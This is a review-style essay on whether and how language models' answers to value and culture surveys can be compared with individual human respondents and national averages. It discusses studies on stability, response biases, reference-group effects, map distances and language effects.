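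The best evidence for the account is that models can be very good informants. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that language models predicted these norms more accurately than nearly all individuals did.

Language models are much worse at describing how societies differ. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compares models' estimates with a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviors are in ten situations each. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated every society's average ratings. Their estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real averages did. For a typical scenario, the correlation between estimated and real averages across societies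 was only 0.23 to 0.33, depending on the model.

The models did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgar behavior. That would fit the idea that unspoken norms leave little trace in a corpus.

They also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming a society. For three of the four models, the resulting profile was closest to the model's own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the US came second. When the profiles were compared with people's actual answers, however, the US ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. A model may therefore be giving its estimate of American answers when no society is named. Alternatively, its default ratings may shape its estimates for Americans.

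*Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found further errors in models' judgments of how people react when someone breaks a norm. The models' answers varied less than people's and predicted more punishment and intervention.

Pothugunta and Lalor (2026), in *Carefully Considering Culture*, used cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed to find a group's shared answers when there is no answer key. It measures how far one common pattern explains the agreement between respondents. Ten models answered World Values Survey questions for ten countries, with six prompts each. The researchers compared the models' agreement with that of human respondents in 12 subject areas, separately for more and less ethnically diverse countries. In 18 of the 24 comparisons, the models agreed with each other more than people did. The models' consensus answers also matched people's on at least 80% of the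 corruption questions, but on less than half of the science and technology questions, despite the models' strong agreement with each other there.

Someone who defends the account can say that a poor informant is still an informant. Human informants also make mistakes, and critics have dismissed perceived values as mere stereotypes. Chiu and colleagues reply that the perceptions match countries' institutions and often predict behavior better than personal values do. Models can't simply borrow this defense. In people, perceived differences between countries tend to be larger than differences in personal values, whereas the models made differences too small. (The comparison is rough, because Eriksson and colleagues studied norms and most of Chiu and colleagues' examples concern values and beliefs.)

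### What each account predicts

People who hold these accounts rarely say what the accounts imply for a value questionnaire, so most of the predictions below are inferences.

| A model is like... | Stability across contexts | Spread over repeated runs | Correlations between values | Suitable human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One respondent | Stable while the Assistant is speaking | Narrow, as when one person retakes a test | A single profile rises and falls around the value circle | Single respondents |
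| A population | Stable, because its makeup is fixed | Wide, as in a sample of people | Runs correlate as people do | The full distribution of people's answers |
| A superposition | Unstable, even when the change is irrelevant | Depends on which perspective the prompt brings out | Can differ from one context to another | People who share the perspective in question |
| A cultural technology | Varies with the request, as a library search does | Reflects disagreement in the text, but poorly for rare groups | Follow the way texts connect values | The texts, or aggregate data on the people who wrote them |
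| A machine culture | Shifts in ways that human cultures don't | Sometimes zero | Opposites can rise together | None as a match; human data serve only as a contrast |
| An informant | Changes with the group in question, but not with irrelevant context | Narrow, around the perceived consensus | Follow beliefs about which values go together | People's estimates of what others in their group value |

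A narrow spread of value scores is consistent with a respondent, an informant or a machine culture, so it doesn't show which of them a model is. Instability counts against a single respondent, but a defender of that account can always say that the Assistant was no longer the one answering. That defense is only useful if researchers can detect the Assistant without looking at the value scores, for example from the model's internal activity.

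Respondents and informants are easier to tell apart, because people's own values sometimes differ from those they attribute to others. A researcher could ask a model to answer as a Japanese person, first about its own ideal self and then about other Japanese people. If the model ranks independence first for itself and interdependence first for others, it has reproduced the difference between the two kinds of answer. If it ranks interdependence first both times, its "personal" answer probably reflects what people believe about the Japanese. The test requires human data on both questions, but most value surveys ask people only about themselves.

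## Comparing a model with individual respondents

Since most value surveys ask people about themselves, the most direct comparison sets a model's description of itself beside the self-descriptions of single people. Psychologists trust a person's questionnaire scores when they meet four conditions:

- The answers are fairly stable. Someone who puts security first today should mostly still do so next month.
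- Items that are supposed to measure the same value get similar ratings.
- The numbers on the scale mean the same thing to every respondent.
- The scores have some connection with what the person does.

A model could meet one of these conditions and fail the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Early evidence against a stable profile

Kovač and colleagues tested stability in 2023 by changing things that should have no effect on anyone's values. They gave Schwartz's questionnaire to an early ChatGPT model, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and varied the context in three ways:

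- **Music:** before each question, they inserted the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on classical music, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz, reggae or gospel.
- **Conversation:** the model first chatted with GPT-4, which played a human user, about chess, history, grammar, a poem or a joke.
- **Format:** they wrote the question as a chat message, a configuration file, or Python, C++ or LaTeX code.

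They ran the whole questionnaire 50 times in each context, shuffling the answer options. Conversation topics and formats significantly shifted the scores for all ten values, and music shifted all of them except power.

Because a statistically significant shift can still be small, Kovač and colleagues also correlated the model's ten scores in one context with its ten scores in another, and compared the results with those of studies that had surveyed the same people twice.

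| Who answered, and what changed | Average correlation between the two profiles |
|---|---|
| Children aged 10 to 12, three months apart | 0.83 |
| Swedish soldiers, before and after six months in Afghanistan | 0.75 |
| Young adults, at 20 and at 28 | 0.59 |
| GPT-3.5, two music paragraphs | 0.77 to 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, two conversation topics | 0.40 to 0.90 |
| GPT-3.5, two text formats | 0.05 to 0.86 |

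Replacing a paragraph about gospel with one about heavy metal changed the model's profile about as much as six months in a war zone changed the soldiers'. Switching from a chat to C++ code left almost no resemblance between the two profiles, but the human studies have no comparable figure because people filled in an ordinary questionnaire both times. Comparing the model's profiles across conversations is fairer, since people also chat before they fill in surveys. A chat about grammar and a chat about jokes produced profiles that correlated at only 0.40.

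The study's largest numbers are less convincing. Kovač and colleagues report shifts in single values of up to 5.86 standard deviations, compared with at most 0.53 in the human studies. But the human standard deviation measures how much people differ from each other, while the model's measures how much its scores vary when the answer options are shuffled. If the standard deviation is one point for people and a tenth of a point for the model, a half-point shift is 0.5 standard deviations for people and 5 for the model.

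For the second condition, Sühr and colleagues measured how far models agree with opposite statements. Their 2023 study used a 50-statement personality test that about a million people had taken online. Once the ratings of the opposite statements are reversed, a consistent respondent's average should be about the same for those statements as for the rest. Sühr and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the agree bias. It is close to zero for the average person, and 4 for someone who gives every statement the top rating on the five-point scale.

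GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had a bias of 1.5. A respondent who rated extraverted statements 4 and introverted ones 3.5, for example, would have the same bias. GPT-4, the strongest of the three models, had a bias of 0.6, which is higher than that of 89% of people but within the normal human range.

They also checked whether personality items group together in the models' answers as they do in people's. In human data, the 60 items of a second test fall into five groups, one for each of the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Each model took this test 100 times, playing different personas, and none produced five clean groups. Without personas, the answers varied too little to analyze.

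This second failure matters less for treating a model as one person, because the five groups, like correlations between values, appear only across many respondents. It counts against treating the personas as a sample of people. The agree bias matters more for treating a model as one person, because it can appear in a single respondent's answers.

Schwartz's questionnaire has no opposite items, so the nearest check is whether a model rates the items for one value similarly. If a model rates one security item 6 and another 2, their average poorly describes how important security is to the model.

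### Newer models under repeated testing

More recent studies find that a model's answers are often reproducible and differ from those of other models. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on seven questionnaires. The questionnaires have 157 items on personality, morality, attitudes to inequality and other topics. Each model completed them five times in English and five times in Chinese, with every item in a separate request.

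The researchers then trained classifiers on four of the five rounds and tested how well they could identify which model had produced each set of answers in the remaining round. The classifiers were right about 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. When the classifiers were also given data on which items each model had left unanswered, the best one reached about 84%.

Each model's answers therefore contain a pattern that is typical of that model. But a classifier may recognize the model from a few odd answers that are unrelated to its values. Also, none of the seven questionnaires measures Schwartz's values.

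Unanswered items also complicate the comparison. When a model refused, replied that an item did not apply, or gave an unusable answer, the program sent the same item again, up to five attempts in total. Even so, 13% of the items remained unanswered (38% for DeepSeek-V3.2). Extraversion and emotional stability were among the traits with the most unanswered items. If a model declined four times and then picked a number, the study counted the item as answered. A psychologist would hesitate to do that with a person, because "this doesn't apply to me" is informative. Shao and colleagues analyze the remaining gaps as data, but those gaps include formatting errors as well as refusals.

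*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used a Q-sort, a method that rules out yes-saying. Respondents sort statements into columns from least to most important, and each column has a fixed number of places. Thirty-five people from 22 countries and 12 models sorted the same 140 moral statements, based mainly on Schwartz's 19 values. The top and bottom columns held eight statements each. People sorted the statements on a screen, while the models ranked all 140 and a program filled the columns from the ranking. Each model did this ten times at each of two temperatures, giving 240 sorts.

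Some models repeated their sorts more consistently than others. The average correlation between a model's sorts was 1.00 for two small Qwen models, 0.73 for GPT-5.2 and 0.47 for GPT-5.1, all at a temperature of zero. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo, at 0.55, was more consistent than GPT-5.1. Some inconsistency is understandable, because a respondent may not care how 28 middling statements rank against the next 20. Perfect consistency need not reflect firm values either, since a model that copied the statements in the order of the prompt would also score 1.00 if that order never changed.

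The human sorts fell into three viewpoints. Twenty-two people stressed empathy and protection, eight stressed civic decency, and five stressed liberty and accountability. The models' average rankings correlated only weakly with even the closest viewpoint, with a median correlation of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33 across the 24 combinations of model and temperature. We would need to know how strongly each person's sort correlates with its closest viewpoint to tell whether the models are unusual.

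Zheng and colleagues put more weight on comparing the "geometry" of human and model values. They place the 140 statements in one space for people and another for a model, then check whether the same statements lie near each other in both. But the human space reflects disagreements between people, while the model's reflects differences between ten runs of the same model. If a model is like one respondent, those differences are mostly noise, and there is no reason to expect them to resemble disagreements between people. The two Qwen models that repeated themselves exactly had no differences between runs, so they could not get a score, although they behaved most like a person with settled priorities.

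In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sent 150,000 queries, spread over 625 scenarios, to each of 106 models. They compared the models' answers with those of about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, converting both sets into scores on Schwartz's ten values. The models' answers varied when the researchers repeated a question but stayed around a stable center. For 11 of 21 representative models, the scores varied less than those of the people within any national group.

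This pattern fits treating a model as one respondent, but Zhang and colleagues describe each model as a distribution, because a single average would hide the variation. Part of their evidence that models stick to their positions is irrelevant to values, because it comes from a task in which GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 guessed which emoji belonged to a tweet and often gave the same wrong answer.

### Does repetition answer the objection about context?

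Suppose a model gives one profile every time we ask in a chat and a very different profile every time we ask in C++. Its answers are perfectly reproducible within each format, but Kovač and colleagues' objection still stands, because repeating a question under fixed conditions measures only random variation. To answer the objection, a researcher has to change the conditions too.

The 2026 studies did this to a limited extent. Shao and colleagues trained classifiers on English answers and tested them on Chinese ones. The best classifier identified the model 78% of the time, and 73% when the languages were swapped, so much of what distinguishes the models persisted across languages. The researchers also tried a second version of the instructions. GPT-5.4's answers changed little, while some other models' answers changed more, but the two versions were about two months apart, and updates to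 the models may have contributed.

Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 two wordings of the same prompt, with three runs per wording. The average rankings under the two wordings correlated at only 0.10 at a temperature of 0 and 0.30 at a temperature of 0.7. Random variation can't explain such low correlations. Single runs with the same wording had a rank correlation of about 0.48, so averages of three runs, which are less noisy, should have correlated at about 0.74 if the wording made no difference. This is one model on a demanding task, but it shows that sensitivity to irrelevant changes persisted after GPT-3.5.

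*Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) profiled nine models using their responses to concrete scenarios. It compared the profiles across kinds of situation, which it calls registers, such as giving advice, speaking in the first person and carrying out a task. Within one register, two halves of the scenarios gave almost the same profile, with an average correlation of 0.93. Between registers the average was 0.76, but individual correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. Profiles from two advice registers closely resembled each other (0.89), while first-person and task profiles were much less similar (0.63).

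An average of 0.76 seems consistent with a general profile that varies somewhat by situation, as most people's do. Someone can be more cautious at work than with friends and still be a cautious person. But models have a lot in common. Most models in Shao and colleagues' study, for instance, rated fairness high and dominance low. Two profiles of the same model may therefore correlate well only because any two models' profiles would. We would need to know whether a model's profile in one situation resembles its own profile in a second situation more than it resembles other models' profiles in that second situation. Shao and colleagues' test across languages comes close to this, and the same test across conversation topics and text formats would address the 2023 objection directly.

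### A scale without a reference group

Even a perfectly stable model may use the rating scale differently from people. When people rate themselves, they compare themselves with others around them. Heine, Lehman and colleagues, in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call the resulting distortion the reference-group effect. (A Likert scale is a scale such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".)

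They illustrate it with height. Suppose men average 173 cm in one country and 183 cm in another. A 175 cm man in the first country will feel a little tall, and a 180 cm man in the second will feel a little short. If both rated how tall they are, the shorter man would give the higher rating. The larger the real difference between the countries, the more the ratings hide it.

The same could happen with values. Experts on East Asia mostly agree that East Asians are more collectivist than North Americans, but surveys often fail to show this. Of the 76 comparisons Heine and colleagues reviewed, 42 went in the expected direction and 34 in the opposite one, which is no better than chance.

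They then tested their explanation on 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. Everyone filled in the same questionnaire three times: once as usual, once comparing themselves with most Japanese, and once comparing themselves with most North Americans. The usual version gave only weak support for the expected difference. When people compared themselves with people from the other culture, Canadians clearly described themselves as more independent and Japanese as more interdependent. When they compared themselves with their compatriots, the pattern reversed.

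To rule out the possibility that participants were repeating stereotypes about each other's countries, Heine and colleagues looked at data from about 1,700 people who had not been told whom to compare themselves with. Canadians of Asian descent described themselves as less independent and more interdependent than Canadians of European descent, but the expected pattern did not appear between Canada and Japan. A cultural difference that is clearer within one country than between two would be odd unless people compare themselves with a standard that is shared within a country but not between countries.

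Heine and colleagues' argument about people also raises a problem for models. A person's answer makes sense relative to their family, colleagues and neighbors, even if we don't know exactly who those are, but a model has no such group. It learned from text by people who each compared themselves with different others. When it rates itself 4 out of 6 on following customs, the standard might be the average writer in its training data, the user it is talking to, or other chatbots.

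Centered scores have the same problem. A devout woman in a very religious village and a moderately religious man in a secular city might both give tradition a 4. Centering would not correct this distortion, because her village raises her standard for tradition but not for pleasure or achievement. The Q-sort is less affected, since a respondent who must choose between obedience and freedom compares the two values rather than herself with other people.

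Researchers could look for a model's implicit standard by repeating the experiment with the Canadians and Japanese. They would ask the model to rate itself first with no comparison group, then compared with most Americans, most Japanese, and so on. If the ratings with no comparison group are closest to those compared with Americans, the model's scores are more comparable with Americans' scores than with Japanese people's.

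### Scoring each person's agreement with a model

Most studies of models and human values compare a model with a country's average. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) instead compared ten models with each of the 50,116 respondents to the 2023–2024 round of the European Social Survey, who came from 29 European countries and Israel. The models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, answered 47 questions on values and opinions, including the 21 items of a short Schwartz questionnaire. Each model received each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

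For a question with *R* answer options, the agreement between a person and a model is:

agreement = 1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / *R*

If a person answers 2 on a six-point item and the model answers 5, their agreement is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. Averaging over all the questions gives each person one agreement score for each model.

The average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75 on the questions that every model answered. These averages are hard to interpret because a respondent who stays near the middle of the scale will almost always score well. On a scale from 0 to 10, a model that always answers 5 scores at least 0.55 with everybody, while one that always answers 10 can score as low as 0.09. Wightman and colleagues single out the two models with the highest averages, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, for tending to choose the middle of the scale. Extreme answering did not explain their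 main findings, but they think it may have affected the results for these two models.

A high average doesn't show that a model resembles any particular person either. With this formula, a group's median answer agrees best with the group, so a model that gave the median answer to every question would get the highest possible average, although perhaps nobody in Europe gives that combination of answers. A better test of whether a model could pass for an individual is to compare how close it comes to its most similar respondents with how close people come to each other.

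A model's most common answer also doesn't show how consistently the model gave it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same answer all 20 times on 77% of the questions, but DeepSeek V4 did so on only 15%. And the analysis leaves out eight questions that at least one model did not answer. Most of them were about controversial topics or specific institutions, where a person's answer might be especially revealing.

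The agreement scores are more useful for showing which people a model agrees with. Wightman and colleagues predicted each person's score from their country, from 15 other characteristics such as education, income and religion, or from both. Country alone explained 7.3% of the variation in agreement for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. The 15 characteristics together explained about as much as country did, or less. Country and the 15 characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%.

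Even for Claude Opus 4.6, more than 70% of the variation in agreement was between people in the same country. On average, Swedes agreed with the models most and Bulgarians least, with a gap of 0.09, or about half a point per question on a six-point scale. Many Bulgarians will have agreed with a given model more than many Swedes did, which a comparison of national averages would not show.

Country still mattered more than any other single characteristic. Protestants and Muslims, the religious groups furthest apart, differed by 0.05, and men and women by 0.01. The differences between countries also hardly shrank when the researchers reweighted the samples so that every country had a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on. So Swedes' closer agreement with the models isn't just a result of more of them being, for example, well educated.

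The choice of questions made a large difference. For most of the models, country explained much less on the 21 Schwartz items, and less than the personal characteristics did. Many of the other questions are about topics such as gay rights and European unification, and Wightman and colleagues suggest that answers to these may mainly reflect a country's politics and media. A study that measures "values" with opinion questions will therefore tend to find that country matters.

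These percentages describe variation among people, not models, in how far their answers were from a model's one fixed set of answers. If we replaced the model with a retired teacher from Ghent, people's country would also explain some of the variation in how closely they agreed with her, but we wouldn't conclude from this that her value profile was that of a culture.

### From the questionnaire to behavior

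A person's value scores are interesting mainly because they help predict what the person will do. This connection looks weak for models. Didenko and colleagues found that models' questionnaire scores barely correlate with how they complete described situations, and two other studies also suggest a weak connection.

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) profiles eight open models using standard questionnaires on values and personality. It also profiles them by measuring how likely each model is to produce responses that express different values when given everyday user queries. The two profiles differ substantially.

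The study's proposed explanation is that questionnaire items contain obvious cues about what they measure, so a model can recognize the trait and give the socially desirable answer. For example, an item about how important it is to help others is easy to recognize as a test of kindness, but a request for advice about a difficult colleague lacks such an obvious cue, even though the reply may be kind or unkind.

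The contrast was clearer when the researchers gave the model a persona with a particular demographic background. Its questionnaire answers shifted much as those of real people with that background would, but its responses to everyday queries did not. The model had apparently learned how different people fill in questionnaires, though this had little influence on how it replied to users.

Social desirability can't be the whole explanation. In *Your LLM, Your Style*, the largest gap between questionnaire and behavior was 47.5 points, on negative urgency, the tendency to act rashly when upset. The models often described themselves as more impulsive than they were in concrete scenarios, whereas social desirability would have led them to describe themselves as less impulsive. They may have answered such items as a typical human would, but behaved in the scenarios like the calm assistants their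 developers had trained them to be.

People don't always act on their stated values either, so a gap between a model's questionnaire answers and its responses to users doesn't alone disqualify it as a respondent. Researchers could judge whether the gap is unusually large by having people fill in the questionnaire and then answer the same user queries as the models.

Real conversations would be a still better test of behavior, but they are harder to interpret than prepared queries. Users choose the topics, and someone who asks for help with a business plan will get a reply about success rather than tradition. A count of the values a chatbot expressed in a million conversations would therefore partly be a profile of its users. Two models with different users could seem to have different values even if they would give the same reply to every request. Sending the same real requests to several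 models would avoid this problem and show whether the models that score highest on a value in the questionnaire also express it most in their replies.

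## Comparing a model with national averages

Researchers who compare a model with countries usually reduce each country to its average answers and find the country closest to the model. The result depends on which questions they ask, how they turn answers into positions, and how they measure distance.

### From ten answers to a point on a map

Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models on the Inglehart-Welzel map in four steps:

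1. They took the ten survey questions behind the map.
2. They asked most of the models every question in ten versions, which described the respondent as an average human being, a typical person, a world citizen and so on.
3. They standardized each answer by subtracting the average human answer and dividing by the standard deviation of people's answers. For example, if people average 4 with a standard deviation of 3, a 10 becomes +2. They then multiplied the ten standardized answers by the weights of the two components and added them up to get two scores, PC1 and PC2.
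4. They rescaled the scores to the units of the published map, averaged them over the ten versions, and measured the straight-line distance *d* to each of 107 countries.

In symbols, with *m* for the model and *c* for the country:

x = 1.81 · PC1 + 0.38

y = 1.61 · PC2 − 0.01

d = √((x_m − x_c)² + (y_m − y_c)²)

GPT-4o was closest to Finland (a distance of 0.20), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and farthest from Jordan (4.10) and Libya (4.00). GPT-4-turbo was closest to the Netherlands, GPT-3.5-turbo to Sweden, and GPT-4 to Australia.

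The weights in the third step came from individuals' answers. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026), a later replication, also used individuals' answers, but Nguyen and Ahmad used country averages. This choice affects the scale as well as the axes. Suppose individuals and country averages both center on 4, but the standard deviation is 3 among individuals and 1.5 among countries. A model that scores 10 is then two standard deviations above the average person and four above the average country. This may partly explain why some models landed so far out on Nguyen and Ahmad's map, such as GPT-4o-mini at 6.05 on the self-expression axis. Nguyen and Ahmad also kept the constants 1.81 and 1.61, which apply to scores computed from individuals. Even so, they placed GPT-4o only about 0.45 units from the reference position they took from the earlier study.

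### Why the nearest country is weak evidence

Suppose people's scores in two countries follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, and the averages are half a standard deviation apart. The halfway point is then a quarter of a standard deviation from each average. About 40% of the people in each country are on the far side of it, so we would assign them to the wrong country if we went by the nearest average.

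Two countries typically differ by about 0.4 within-country standard deviations on a survey item with 8% of its variance between countries, the European average mentioned earlier. A difference of half a standard deviation is therefore not unusually small.

The rule does worse with more countries. For example, the averages of five countries might lie in a row, each half a standard deviation from the next. People in the middle country would then be closest to their own country's average only if they were within a quarter of a standard deviation of it, and just 20% would be. If the middle country also had neighbors at the same spacing on a second, unrelated axis, the share would fall to 4%.

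Even a perfect match with a country's average is weak evidence that someone comes from that country. In the example with two equally large countries, someone who scores exactly at the first country's average has only a 53% chance of coming from there.

The average of a large group is much more informative. The average score of 1,000 randomly chosen Finns would be very close to Finland's average and far from Jordan's. A distance of 0.20 would be good evidence if GPT-4o's answers came from a random sample of some population, but they came from ten wordings of one instruction, at a temperature of zero. Andorra was practically as close as Finland. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer as someone born and living in Finland, its distance from Finland rose to 2.43.

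### The model as one more country

Two studies from 2023 compared models with countries on far more than ten questions. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) treated OpenAI's GPT almost literally as a population. They asked it each World Values Survey question 1,000 times, about the size of a national sample, and added its answers to those of 94,278 people from 65 countries.

Atari and colleagues compared GPT with different countries on 262 variables and found it closest to the United States and Uruguay, and farthest from countries such as Ethiopia and Pakistan. They also correlated GPT's answers with each country's average answers. This correlation was weaker for countries that differed more culturally from the United States (*r* = −0.70 across 49 countries). They describe GPT as biased toward WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) societies.

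In a principal component analysis, the first two components, which explain 34.3% of the variation, gave much the same picture. But GPT was an outlier on the third and fourth components, where it resembled no country. A map of only the first two components would have made GPT look like an ordinary Western country.

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. They compared the probability the model gave to each answer option with the share of people in each country who chose that option. Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between the two distributions, so identical distributions score 1, and the score falls as they overlap less. The model's answers were most similar to those of people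 in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

The most similar country can still be very different from the model. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, but 41% of Americans, 49% of people in Turkey and 83% of Russians chose it. The United States is the closest of the three to the model, but the gap between them is about 40 percentage points, compared with less than 8 between the United States and Turkey.

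Some models from non-Western companies also lean Western. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries and found that American values persist in the Chinese models. So we can't infer a model's position from its developer's nationality.

### Three measures, three verdicts

A distance between averages ignores how people's answers are distributed, and a distance between distributions on single questions ignores how the answers go together. Imagine two questions with a scale from 1 to 10, two countries, and a model that answers both questions many times:

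| | Answers to question 1 | Answers to question 2 | Correlation between the two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | Half say 5, half say 6 | Half say 5, half say 6 | 0 |
| Country B | Half say 1, half say 10 | Half say 1, half say 10 | +1 |
| Model | Half the runs say 1, half say 10 | Half the runs say 1, half say 10 | 0 |

Every average in the table is 5.5, although people in country A nearly agree and people in country B are as divided as the scale allows. If we compare averages, the model matches both countries exactly. If we compare the distribution of answers to each question, the model matches B and has nothing in common with A. If we compare correlations, the model matches A, because in country B everyone who says 1 to the first question also says 1 to the second.

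Something similar happens with real data. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small open models. He put the whole questionnaire in one conversation and treated each conversation as a respondent, so he could also measure how a model's answers correlate. He used three measures:

- the mean squared difference between the model's answers and a country's averages, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1
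- the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of answers
- the self-correlation distance, which compares the correlations between all pairs of questions in the model's answers with the same correlations among people

He also applied the measures to pairs of countries, which shows how large a distance has to be before it means much. The models in this table explained their reasoning before answering, and he sampled their answers at random instead of always taking the likeliest one:

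| | Mean squared difference | Kullback-Leibler divergence | Self-correlation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between pairs of countries | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| Mistral and the United States | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| LLaMA 3 and the United States | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |

By the first measure, Mistral is about as close to the United States as Western countries are to each other. By the third, it is farther from the United States than any two of the countries are from each other. It is also farther from it than LLaMA 3 is, although LLaMA 3 did worse on the other two measures. Libovický found that Mistral's answers were too strongly correlated with each other, especially on social and political questions. This may be partly because all the questions were asked in one conversation.

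The first measure also depends on whether the model's answers vary. When Mistral reasoned but always gave its most likely output, its mean squared difference from the United States rose from 0.022 to 0.188, far more than the 0.069 between Germany and Iran. But a fixed set of answers is like one respondent's questionnaire, and one respondent usually differs a lot from any average. If Americans' answers had a standard deviation of 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, a randomly chosen American's expected squared difference from the American average would be 0.3² = 0.09, which is also more than the difference between Germany and Iran.

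The number of samples also matters. Libovický needed about 100 for a stable mean squared difference and several hundred for a stable Kullback-Leibler divergence, but most earlier studies used one to ten.

### Changing the format

Even with a fixed measure, the result should not depend on arbitrary details of the questionnaire. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested this in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) with five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They asked 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' dataset, reversed the order of the answer options, and had the models reply with either a number or the full text of an option.

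These changes often shifted the answers by more than the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. On four-point questions, moving to the next option is a change of 0.33, so a model that moved one option in the same direction on about a third of them would shift by about 0.114 on average. The order of options also affects people's answers, and the study has no figure for how much the national averages would have moved. Format can therefore change a model's apparent position, but we don't know whether it affects models more than it would affect countries.

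Khan and colleagues also showed that the available answers can create or remove a national bias. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose. Khan and colleagues also found differences between 11 countries when they used a four-point scale with no neutral option. When they added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time. The forced choice could still have revealed a slight preference that the neutral option hides. But we can't tell from either result alone how GPT-4o would treat people from those countries.

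Second, they asked whether a model that resembles a culture on some dimensions also resembles it on others. They had models answer Hofstede's questionnaire for 65 countries and sorted the countries into groups based on all six dimensions. Then they repeated the sorting with fewer dimensions. With only a few, the new groups matched the original ones about as poorly as random groups would. The groups matched well only with most of the dimensions included.

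Real countries' scores gave the same result, so it is not a defect specific to models. Hofstede's dimensions are meant to measure different things, and a country's power distance score may be little help in predicting its indulgence score. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer from a model's "American" score on individualism that its other values are American too.

Nguyen and Ahmad studied stability on the cultural map itself. They rewrote the instructions in a friendly and a combative tone, and the position of one model, Mistral-7B, moved by up to 2.41 units. Another, Qwen2.5-3B, moved by at most 0.11. For each model and question, they also computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

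noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over prompts) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question (42%). GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions. The denominator is the spread between models, not between countries, so the ratio could be high even if every model answered 9 or 10 on homosexuality, clearly above a country that averages 3. A high ratio is therefore a reason not to rank models as more or less Western on that question, but the models may still differ reliably from many countries.

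Some models had no position on the map because they refused at least one of the ten questions it requires. Llama 3.1 8B refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. As an illustration, Nguyen and Ahmad filled in AceGPT's missing answer with the midpoint of the scale, which placed the model near East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no Arab country nearby. They point out that cautious models tend to refuse the questions that best separate cultures.

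### Changing the language

If a model learns each culture's values from writing in its language, questions in Chinese should produce answers more typical of Chinese culture. *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) found this effect in GPT and the Chinese model ERNIE, which gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese and more independent and analytic ones in English.

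*The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025) accepts that these patterns occurred but criticizes the study's methods and its conclusion that they reflect deep-seated cultural tendencies. In Hu and colleagues' seagull task, ERNIE showed the opposite pattern, choosing related pairs more often in English.

Most comparisons with survey data suggest that asking a model questions in another language changes its answers but doesn't reliably bring them closer to those of the language's speakers. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers remained closer to those of Americans than to those of Russians. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, found no consistent link between how well models handle a language and how closely their answers match the opinions of its speakers. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that the position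 models treat as politically neutral also shifts with the language, but the size and direction of the shift depend on the topic.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), the largest of these studies, tested ten models on 63 survey questions in 11 languages. Naming a culture in the prompt brought the models' answers closer to that culture's values than translating the prompt did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. With every type of prompt, the answers stayed close to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

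These four countries may have little in common with the models beyond moderate averages, since the models gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on some, such as social tolerance.

Language is also a poor substitute for country. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) used the languages of each country's survey interviews to ask GPT-4o-mini how justifiable various actions are. For countries with interviews in several languages, they weighted the model's answers by the number of interviews in each language. Two countries whose interviews were all in Spanish therefore get identical model answers, however much their people differ.

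The model was compared with each country in two ways, by the correlation between their answers across questions and by the average size of the difference. These measures can give different results. For example, a model that is exactly two points stricter than a country on every question has a perfect correlation of 1 with it, but an average difference of 2. On both measures, the model studied generally matched English-speaking and Western European countries more closely than others.

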